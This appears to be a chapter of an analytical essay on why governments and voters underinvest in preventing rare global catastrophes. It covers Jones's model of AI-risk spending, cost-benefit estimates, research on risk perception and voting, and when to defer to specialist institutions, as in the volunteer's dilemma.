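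Restraint usually needs little money, so the amount spent on it is a poor measure of whether it is working. The taboo on using nuclear weapons has held since 1945, although AI Impacts notes several occasions when breaking it would have brought a military advantage. A state can be tempted to break a ban because it would keep the advantage for itself and share the danger with others. AI Impacts expected the same temptation in a race between governments to build superhuman AI, but classed the technical work of making AI safe as a "single best effort", meaning that one successful project could provide the benefit for everyone. Companies now lead AI development, and a published safety method does not protect anyone from a developer who ignores it.

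The classification is a fairly good guide to how neglected asteroids and climate change are. It cannot explain why the chemical weapons treaty has so many more staff than the biological one, since both depend on mutual restraint. It also fits solar geoengineering poorly. Barrett lists this as a single best effort, but one country might be able to dim the sun for everybody, including countries that object, so the danger could be too much geoengineering. Anomaly similarly argues that the framework suits outcomes everyone can recognise as beneficial, and that Barrett stretches it to cases where people disagree.

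### Jones's estimate for AI

Showing that incentives are weak does not show how much the world should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, addresses this with a model in which people divide their income y between consumption c and protection x. They face the risk of extinction once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and enjoy the rest of their lives if they survive it. They choose x to maximise

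u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, with c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after they spend x, V is the value of their future lives, and β discounts that future by about 1% a year. The best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to protection, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption.

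American agencies value a life at about $10 million and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so v is roughly 180. With a risk of 1% and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of income. The result is this large mainly because the value of life is high. Someone who values their life at $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

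The full model needs a curve showing how spending reduces the risk. At Jones's baseline values, the risk without protection is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption.

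| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk without protection is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also drew the uncertain values at random ten million times, with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Leigh presents this average as the baseline result, but the best level varied widely between runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

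Jones compares these sums with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The comparison shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a danger they can see. This gives some support to the high value of life, but none to the curve. Nobody has spent anything like a year's GDP on AI safety, so the effect of spending that much is a guess. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not give the exact right number.

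The model also assumes that society acts as one decision-maker, so it leaves out free-riding. It estimates how much people should spend if they could act together. A single country that weighed the costs against only its own benefits would spend less.

### When low spending is right

Some risks are too small, or too hard to reduce, to justify any spending. In Jones's model, the best amount is zero when, approximately,

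ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of GDP. At the baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would be 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, and 0.6 if spending were five times less effective. In both cases the model's recommended spending is zero, so an error of a little more than threefold can change the recommendation from 15.8% of GDP to nothing. Estimates of risks from new technologies often differ by more than that.

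In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Apocalypse Next* (2024), Stephen Davies accepts that it can be reasonable to conclude that a risk is real and still spend nothing on it, because the money has other uses. But he rejects the broader advice to ignore global catastrophes, partly because he thinks people underestimate the chance that one will happen soon. He also denies that work on these risks must compete with other useful activity, which is hard to reconcile with his own emphasis on opportunity costs.

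Economic growth may make societies safer. Richer societies have built better sanitation and hospitals, and Leigh credits better detection with lowering the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, although detecting an eruption does not stop it. People who already live comfortably also give up less satisfaction when they spend a dollar on protection. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great dangers but too poor to spend enough on preventing them. If so, faster growth might be safer because it would shorten this period.

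The benefits of AI could justify a large risk. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) considers AI that would greatly speed up growth but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, people would accept a chance of up to 33%. More risk-averse people would accept only 2% or less, because extra consumption adds little to a comfortable life. But if AI also halved death rates, even they would accept about 25%, because to someone who cares only about their own survival, dying of cancer is as bad as dying because of AI. This reasoning fails for anyone who also cares whether humanity continues, since cancer leaves other people alive.

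Growth does not solve free-riding either. A richer country can afford more protection, but it still receives only its own share of the benefit. If the growth comes from dangerous technologies, A may rise before anyone has spent the new wealth on D.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

A list of measures with prices makes it easier to judge whether effective protection is available to buy. Shulman and Thornley drew up such a list for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, better inspection of nuclear programmes and research on AI safety. They project that the measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that the measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

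The benefit is calculated using standard government methods. If a catastrophe would kill 5 billion of 9 billion people, cutting its risk by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. The value per life and the discount rate were both chosen to keep this estimate low. With a cut of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefit is more than five times the cost.

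The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, which they defend mainly as a low bar. On their other cautious figures, the measures would break even if the risk fell by about 0.06 points. They put the risk over the decade at about 1.85%, using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Breaking even would therefore require removing a thirtieth of the risk, or a third if the true risk were ten times lower.

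The argument is firmer for pandemics because it does not depend on guesses about unprecedented disasters. Pandemics and biological weapons account for about $300 billion, or $30 billion a year, of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, cutting its yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the $30 billion cost. A cut to 0.85% would be worth only $24 billion a year.

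Shulman and Thornley's list also gives a reason for caution about Jones's results. It allows up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, while 1% of American GDP over the same period is about $2.8 trillion. Jones estimates how much protection would be worth buying if his curve were right, whereas Shulman and Thornley price particular measures. His results support looking hard for more projects, but not spending trillions before anyone has found them.

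Free-riding explains only some of the underspending. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion programme that would also cut the risk by 0.1 points, but the United States would gain only $646 billion from it, so a coalition would have to share the bill. Their $400 billion list, however, would be worth it for the United States even if it paid the whole bill, as the programme was for the country with 25% in the earlier example. The case for the list doesn't depend on concern for distant generations, since about 80% of the American life-years it would save belong to people already alive. Unless these estimates are far too optimistic, the American government is neglecting measures that would benefit its own citizens, and part of the reason must be how voters and officials treat rare disasters.

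## Why rare disasters get little attention from voters and officials

Work on a risk can be funded even if the risk gets little attention. Few voters think about chemical weapons inspectors, but the inspectors have a budget because the members of a treaty have committed to paying for them. Attention matters more where no such commitment exists. A minister has time for only a handful of subjects, and officials write proposals on the ones the minister asks about. If nobody raises a risk, officials won't draft a proposal for the finance ministry to consider.

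Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, give several reasons why catastrophic risks get little attention. Each risk is unlikely to materialise, most have no precedent for governments to learn from, and many may not arrive for decades, long after today's politicians have left office. People with the relevant technical knowledge also tend to work outside government. Recchia and Belfield make an exception for national defence, where planners often have procedures for extreme risks, so low probability alone evidently does not stop governments from planning.

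### Memory as a guide to danger

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with the letter R, which is more often the third letter of an English word than the first. Words that begin with R are easier to recall, and most respondents wrongly guessed that they were more common. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, applies the finding to estimates of risk. Nobody alive remembers a supervolcanic eruption, so people who rely on memory will tend to treat one as practically impossible.

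The evidence on real dangers is more mixed. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the frequency of various causes of death. Yudkowsky reports that people knew roughly which causes killed many and which killed few, but severely overestimated the rare ones. People can overestimate these causes and still neglect rare disasters, because a rare cause of death in a large country still kills somebody most years, and newspapers report it. Everyone is familiar with tornadoes, though a tornado is unlikely to kill any particular person, while a supervolcano is both unlikely and unfamiliar. The survey also asked people about each cause directly, whereas nobody asks about a neglected risk.

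Experience can make people less careful too. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, a warning may work at first but lose its effect as people repeatedly take the risk without harm. The same process probably affects people who live near a quiet volcano. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, there is a 96% chance that it won't erupt in forty years, and each quiet year will make the warnings seem more exaggerated to residents.

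Even people who have lived through disasters do not reliably support prevention. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes an American study in which people in the fire-prone parts of northern California or on hurricane coasts were no more willing to pay for long-term preparedness than people with little exposure to disasters. The researchers attributed opposition to a lack of information. Availability may therefore explain whether people think of a danger, but it explains less well what they want their government to do about it, since people who have been through a flood, for example, may remember the relief payment better than the lack of a levee.

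### Insensitivity to scale

Concern also grows much more slowly than the number of victims. In a survey by the economist William Desvousges and colleagues, people offered roughly as much to save a small number of birds from oil ponds as to save a vastly larger number. Economists dispute how much such surveys reveal about willingness to pay, since respondents don't have to pay anything. But if the pattern holds for human deaths, people will undervalue the largest catastrophes most, because their concern levels off while the expected loss keeps rising with the death toll.

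Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tested this in a survey of 1,000 Americans. They asked one group how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 20%. Another group first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5%. The comparison evidently helped people grasp the difference in scale, but only partly. Judged by expected deaths alone, the threshold for eight billion people should be 8,000 times lower than the threshold for one million.

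The lower threshold made no difference to priorities. Participants compared reducing extinction risk with five current issues, such as healthcare and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the current issue) to +3 (strongly prefer reducing extinction risk). The averages were 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the group that had considered the city, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply probabilities by consequences. The training did not change their priorities either, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

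These results count against the idea that people neglect extinction mainly because they have never done the multiplication. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed. Yet of the two control groups, questioned two months apart on the same scale, one slightly favoured extinction risk (an average of 0.54) and the other slightly favoured the current issues (−0.68). Something changed the answers, perhaps the wording of the earlier questions, so people probably do not hold these opinions deeply.

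### How bad extinction seems

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He disagreed, because only extinction removes all future generations. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned this comparison into an experiment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. People who chose the difference between 80% and 100% found extinction "uniquely bad".

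Other groups read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long and happy future for humanity if it survived. The table gives the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
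|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, and forget the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. The main result held in all three samples of people with no special commitment to the subject, although the same team ran all the studies. The sterilisation result, which supports the explanation about sympathy for victims, was weaker and was not statistically significant in the American sample. The effect of the reminder is also hard to interpret, because telling people what to consider just before asking their opinion may steer them as well as remind them.

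The majority are not clearly mistaken either. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because it harms living people can consistently judge the loss of the first 80% of humanity to be worse than the loss of the remaining 20%. The finding also explains only a little about neglect. It might explain why people do not rank extinction far above other catastrophes, but someone who thinks losing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as extinction still has strong reason to want protection from both.

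Disbelief does not seem to be the cause either. In one of the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. Taken literally, 5% means 400 million expected deaths. The median American answers were that the world spends about 2% of its income on preventing extinction and should spend 11%, and 63% of the Americans agreed that prevention should be society's highest priority. But when another American sample had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

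The percentages are rough, since many people struggle with probabilities and an earlier study that asked a different question found that only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within a century. The ranking is more informative about politics, because people can agree that something is a top priority without giving anything up, but to rank it highly they have to put something else lower, as they would in a budget.

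### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

Successful prevention is hard to see. If a levee holds, nobody can point to the houses that would otherwise have flooded, whereas a family that receives a relief payment knows what the government did for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether this affects American presidential elections, using election results from 1988 to 2004 and records of federal spending and disaster damage in about 3,000 counties. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for the national swing in each election, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods could not by itself produce the result.

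Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 on average. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Federal spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

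Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. They counted spending and damage by election cycle, meaning the three years before each presidential election. In their data, 1% more preparedness spending over two cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. The steps from there are:

- average damage per cycle was $47.0 billion, so 0.105% of it is $49.4 million
- preparedness spending over two cycles was $670 million, so 1% of it is $6.7 million
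- $49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in one cycle

Projects such as levees last longer than one cycle. With 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, each dollar spent brings about $15 in benefits over all later cycles.

The $15 estimate is very imprecise, since the standard error on the 0.105% figure implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27 per dollar. It is also an average, so if officials fund the most urgent projects first, the next project will save less. On the other hand, it counts only damage to property and crops, not lives. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15 from expert estimates. Preparedness looks worth the money anywhere in that range, so the case against the government's spending pattern does not depend on the $15 figure.

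The reason for this voting pattern is less certain. Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as grants for clearing debris, did not. Since just 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, the data are not enough to tell whether voters were indifferent to prevention or preferred direct payments. Several other explanations fit the data poorly. Voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is unlikely to be the main cause. They rewarded relief from earlier in the term about as much as relief from the final year, which is evidence against the idea that they simply forgot earlier spending. They did not reward large projects any more than small ones, but Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, so they could not test whether publicity would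 have helped.

Voters may reward spending on preparedness when they can see it. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that other differences between the counties could account for this. The 2035 Initiative argues that voters want preparedness as much as relief and that legislators misjudge them. People can value preparedness when someone describes it to them and still not reward it at elections, because they may not know whether their own county received any.

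All this evidence concerns floods, storms and fires, which most American counties experience regularly. A politician who fails to prepare for them can still win back some support with generous relief. After a global catastrophe, there might be nobody able to send relief, and human extinction would leave no voters. Prevention is therefore more valuable for these risks, but politicians have no extra electoral reason to provide it.

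### The tragedy of the uncommons

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argues that the rarest and worst catastrophes do not give societies the chance to learn from experience. In a tragedy of the commons, people deplete a shared resource such as a fishery because each of them gains by taking more, but societies can learn from this and agree on rules. Wiener attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes to three mechanisms. People have no past cases to remember (the "unavailability heuristic"), their feelings do not keep pace with very large numbers of victims ("mass numbing"), and the prospect of punishment or liability does too little to restrain those who create the danger ("underdeterrence").

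These mechanisms call for different remedies. Unavailability and numbing are failures of perception, so realistic exercises or vivid comparisons might reduce them. Underdeterrence would continue even if everyone fully understood the danger. Suppose a company saves money by accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would bankrupt it. It has a 99% chance of getting through a decade unharmed, with lower costs than its careful competitors. Lipsitch (2016) argues that such incentives make it rational for companies and governments to treat unpredictable risks as smaller than they are. A disaster that is unlikely for any one company can be likely across an industry, so society has reason to intervene, for example by making liability insurance compulsory.

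Wiener also expects experts to be more concerned than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public is often more concerned about familiar risks. The surveys support only part of this. In the American survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, close to the median of 6% in a survey of 80 specialists that Coleman and colleagues cite. But the median American said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority, while many specialists would make it the top priority at a far lower probability.

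Asteroids fit Wiener's argument poorly, because no one remembers a catastrophic impact, yet the arrangements for detecting one are good. Rarity must therefore be an obstacle that a cheap, well-defined programme with committed scientists can overcome. Wiener does not recommend precaution against every imaginable disaster, because such precaution can misplace priorities or create another catastrophic risk.

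### The cycle of panic and neglect

*High impact low probability events*, a 2026 research review, describes how people under-prepare for a rare event and then overreact after it, when vivid images lead them to overestimate the chance of a repeat. Interest then fades. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as the top concern. The questions differed slightly, but that probably explains only part of the fall.

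Hurricane Betsy had already hit New Orleans in 1965. The federal government then expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. Healy and Malhotra recount that the completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

Spending against terrorism shows that voters will sometimes support prevention for years. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed thousands of people, left millions with a shared memory and gave them an enemy to blame. Airport screening is also visible to every passenger, unlike a reinforced levee. The case fits the availability account well, but it rules out the broader claim that democracies never pay for prevention. Federal preparedness spending on natural disasters fell from $1.59 to $0.53 per person between the 2000 and 2004 election cycles, which Healy and Malhotra attribute to the shift in priorities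 towards terrorism. Those figures leave out a firefighting grant programme that was mostly about terrorism. With it included, spending rose from $1.75 to $3.55 per person.

Climate change is a harder test of this explanation, because it has had no equivalent of 11 September and most of its harm still lies ahead, yet governments have built treaties and funds around it. Organised advocates are probably part of the reason. Wilson and Fuchs (2009), in *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, call efforts to exploit the availability heuristic "availability campaigns". The publicity gives people examples they would otherwise lack. Heatwaves and floods also provide new examples every year, while destructive asteroid impacts are too rare to do so. But attention has not been enough to control emissions, because each country still gains by leaving the cuts to others.

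There were plenty of warnings before COVID-19. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, yet many rich countries still entered 2020 short of protective equipment, testing capacity and plans for a surge of patients. Perhaps countries that escaped lightly wrongly concluded that the risk was low, as people living beside a volcano may do after quiet years. COVID-19 then led to an enormous surge in spending on vaccines, tests and treatment. That spending can fall after the emergency without this being neglect, because a health service needs fewer tests when fewer people are ill. The relevant measure is whether governments keep paying for laboratories, stockpiles and disease surveillance between outbreaks. Politicians get the least credit for these items, so spending on them should fall most sharply if this account is right.

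A warning event is more useful when someone has a plan ready. In January 2005 experts were already calling the weak levees of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action began only after Katrina. Californians had seen in New Orleans what a failed levee does to people, and supporters of a $4.1 billion flood-control bond on the 2006 ballot cited the hurricane. The bond passed with 64% of the vote. Los Angeles and Orange counties backed it, although most of the money would protect people elsewhere. The measure authorised borrowing for specific works, so the funding did not depend on voters staying concerned about levees.

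## What it means to be better placed, and the argument for leaving risks to specialists

A permanent institution can keep working on a danger after voters have lost interest in it, which is a good reason to create one. It may also be a reason for everyone else to stop working on the danger, but only if the institution is better placed to do the work and actually does it.

An actor is *better placed* to deal with a risk if it can reduce that risk more than another actor could at the same cost. This depends on its authority, information, skill, money and incentives. Authority is the legal power to act, for example to inspect a laboratory or close a border. Information includes science, secret intelligence and unpublished accident records. Skill is the ability to use that information, and money pays for staff and equipment. Incentives are the rewards and penalties that lead people to use the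 other four on one task instead of another.

More of one component doesn't always make up for a lack of another. A foundation with $50 million can hire good scientists within a year or two, but it can't buy the right to enter a foreign weapons site. An inspectorate with full legal access is of little use if its director would be in trouble for finding a violation. Which institution is better placed also depends on the task, even within a single risk. A space agency is better placed than a ministry of agriculture to find an asteroid, but worse placed to feed people after an impact.

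### Mandate, capacity and performance

An institution can have a mandate without the means to carry it out. Suppose a treaty body has the right to inspect 10,000 laboratories and employs 40 inspectors, who can each make 25 visits a year. Together they make 1,000 visits a year, so each laboratory is inspected once a decade on average. If the inspectors choose sites at random, a laboratory that breaks the rules for one year has a 90% chance of not being visited that year.

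Performance is how much lower the risk is than it would be without the institution. A body with plenty of inspectors may still perform badly if, for example, it announces visits months ahead or sends most of its staff to the sites where inspections cause the least diplomatic trouble.

Performance is also the hardest of the three to observe, because a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year whether or not the institution is doing its job. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without the institution, there is an 82% chance of twenty years without one. If the institution halves the yearly risk, that chance rises only to 90%, so twenty years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that it has done so.

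Tests give better evidence. A government can order a dangerous DNA sequence under a false name and see whether the supplier refuses to send it, or send laboratories a disguised sample and time how long they take to identify it. But performance on one task does not show how the institution would cope with a real catastrophe, when many tasks would become urgent at the same time.

### Comparative advantage

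Even if a specialised body is better than an outside group at everything, it can't do everything at once. Economists use *comparative advantage* to divide work in such cases. An actor has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others would by taking it on.

Suppose a health agency and an outside research group cost the same to run. In a year, each can do one of the following:

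| | Pandemic work | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Health agency | 10 units | 8 units |
| Outside group | 2 units | 4 units |

The agency is better at both. But it gives up 10/8 = 1.25 units of pandemic work for each unit of AI work, while the outside group gives up only 2/4 = 0.5 units, so the outside group should take AI. The two then produce 10 units of pandemic work and 4 of AI work. If the agency instead spent half its year producing those 4 units of AI work, it would have time for only 5 units of pandemic work. The outside group could add 2, for a total of 7, which is three fewer than the same people produce when the outside group takes AI.

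The result doesn't depend on equal budgets. If the agency cost ten times as much to run, the outside group would get more done per dollar on both subjects and be better placed for both. But as long as both organisations exist, the outside group still gives up less by working on AI.

The example assumes that the agency does the pandemic work. If it spends the year on hospital waiting lists instead, the world gets 4 units of AI work and no pandemic work. The outside group could then switch and produce 2 units of pandemic work instead of its 4 units of AI work. Switching is worthwhile if a unit of pandemic work is worth more than twice as much as a unit of AI work. That may well be true when nobody else is doing any pandemic work, since the first units would go to the most urgent gaps. The group will miss this option if it relies on the table without checking what the agency is doing.

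Legal powers can also reverse the result. Suppose the AI work consists of making companies open their systems to inspection. The outside group has no legal power to do that, so its output on AI falls from 4 units to zero. If the inspections are necessary, the agency must do them, and the outside group should help with pandemics even though it is bad at them.

### The deferral argument

The case for leaving a risk to specialists has four premises:

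1. A specialised body exists for the risk.
2. The body has the capacity to deal with the risk.
3. Its incentives make it act on the worst cases, as well as on routine ones.
4. Outside effort would add little or do harm.
5. So others may leave the risk to that body.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. If outsiders can add little, they can justifiably stay away whatever the body is like, and the other premises are mainly reasons for believing that they can add little. "Little" must mean little for the cost. Suppose that a thousand donors could each prevent one expected death for $5,000. Each donation is tiny compared with the whole risk, but if every donor stays away for that reason, they fail to prevent a thousand expected deaths that they could have prevented cheaply.

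**Does a specialised body exist?** Most well-known hazards have at least one organisation working on them, but it may cover only part of the risk. Before a threat can cause human extinction, it has to begin, grow to a global scale and then reach everyone. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) match these phases with three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience. If each layer independently stops nine threats in ten, one in a thousand gets through all three, compared with one in ten if prevention is the only layer. A body that is very good at preventing laboratory accidents may have no part in making vaccines or keeping survivors alive.

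Some risks also have no department clearly responsible for them. The University of Cambridge's *Climate change, pandemics, biodiversity loss* explains that governments built armed forces to repel invaders and security agencies to deal with organised crime and terrorism, and that dangers from new technology do not fit neatly into that structure. Someone who favours leaving risks to specialists can reply that several bodies may cover a risk between them, provided that someone looks for the gaps. The Adam Smith Institute's *Why Existential Risks are really really bad* describes a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for a government Chief Risk Officer and clearer lines of accountability. The officer would need enough authority to make a department accept a task it doesn't want, or the gaps would be identified but not filled.

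Outsiders can easily underestimate a specialised body's capacity, because they don't see its classified information or know how much its staff have learned from experience. Some equipment is also too expensive to duplicate. A country with one good high-security laboratory may gain more by keeping it open at night than by building another.

An institution can have ample capacity for an ordinary year and far too little for a catastrophe. A laboratory network that tests 5,000 samples a day may never have a backlog until a pandemic brings 500,000. The best reply is that a specialised body can arrange to borrow extra capacity, for example through standing contracts with private laboratories. Outsiders can check whether such contracts exist, and they should be more confident in a body that has them than in one that merely expects help.

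**Will it act on the worst cases?** A specialised institution may exaggerate the worst cases, because people who spend their careers on one hazard usually care about it and their budget depends on others taking it seriously. But it may still spend its time on routine work, which produces results that a director can report.

Suppose a health agency can spend $20 million on either of two programmes. One treats a common disease and reliably saves 500 lives a year. The other lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 1,000 lives a year in expectation, twice as many. But the pandemic programme has a 99.5% chance of saving no one during a director's five years in office. Even a hard-working and honest director may therefore choose to treat the common disease, because she can then report 2,500 lives saved.

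Governments can partly correct this by reserving some of the agency's budget for extreme cases and requiring it to run regular exercises. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for a body whose funders have done this. A body that deals with only one rare hazard may not face the choice, because it has no common disease to treat.

Where a competent institution has already done the most useful work on a risk, the next project will usually achieve less, and outsiders who don't know what the institution is doing may repeat its work. Outsiders can also do damage. A private group that collects dangerous viruses for research adds another place from which they could escape, and an amateur mediator may give a rival government a false idea of what an official negotiator will accept.

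The outsiders in these examples do the same job as the specialists. Outsiders can also do work that specialists cannot, such as criticising the governments that fund the specialists. Independent scrutiny of nuclear policy is one example. Another is campaigning for a specialised body's budget, which is more valuable when the body is competent. If a $1 million campaign has a 10% chance of winning an underfunded inspectorate another $50 million, the expected gain is $5 million for a body that can spend it well. The quality of a specialised body can therefore be a reason for outsiders to get involved. One objection is that campaigning is also a specialism, and experienced campaigners may already be doing it. Sometimes they are, but this has to be checked like any other claim that somebody else is handling the problem.

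A further objection remains even if all four premises are true. *Democratising Risk* argues that defining existential risk by the loss of a valuable future ties the subject to one group's values. Specialists may know best how to lower the chance of a pandemic by a tenth, but their expertise gives them no special standing to decide how much freedom or income other people should give up for that reduction. This objection leaves the argument for deferring to specialists intact for technical work, but not for a society's choice of goals.

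### How everyone can defer at once

Deferral fails completely if every actor that could handle a risk leaves it to another. For example, a health ministry may assume that the defence ministry is preparing for engineered pathogens, while the defence ministry assumes that the health ministry is. Either ministry could discover the mistake by asking the other.

It can also happen when nobody is mistaken. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analyses a game in which all n players receive a benefit b if at least one of them acts. Each player who acts bears a cost c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, they all get nothing. Every player would rather act than see the group fail, but would prefer somebody else to do it.

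Suppose five foundations each value an independent audit of vaccine stockpiles at $100 million, and any one of them could commission it for $10 million. They decide separately, and no foundation has more reason to act than the others. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all of them act with the same probability p and none would gain by changing its own behaviour, acting and waiting must be equally attractive. A foundation that acts gets b − c for certain. A foundation that waits gets b unless the other n − 1 all wait too. So

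b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

which simplifies to (1 − p)^(n−1) = c/b. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, derives the chance of success from this condition. The chance of failure, meaning that all n players wait, is

(1 − p)^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

With the audit's cost at one tenth of its benefit, the numbers are as follows:

| Number of actors | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
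|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

The chance that nobody acts rises with the size of the group and approaches 10%. For any one foundation, the chance that all the others wait is always 10%, because otherwise either acting or waiting would be the better choice. In a small group, the foundation is also likely to act itself, which lowers the chance that nobody acts, but in a large group it almost never acts, so that chance stays close to 10%. Waiting doesn't make the foundations better off on average, since each expects to gain $90 million, the same as it would have gained by paying for the audit itself.

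*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* makes the point that people are less likely to fail to provide a public good when failure would do more damage. If the cost of acting were a thousandth of the benefit, the chance that nobody acts would never exceed 0.1%. But the benefit here is the benefit as each actor sees it. For a global catastrophe, that may be only a small share of the total benefit of prevention, which the actor may also have underestimated.

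The game has other equilibria in which exactly one player acts and the rest rely on it. These are much better for the group, which gets the benefit for certain and without duplicated effort. The difficulty is choosing who acts. Diekmann found a definite answer to what a rational player should do, but only for players who can communicate freely. A mandate can solve the same problem by making it known in advance who will act. This is perhaps the best argument for deferral, because it makes everybody else's inaction part of a sensible division of labour.

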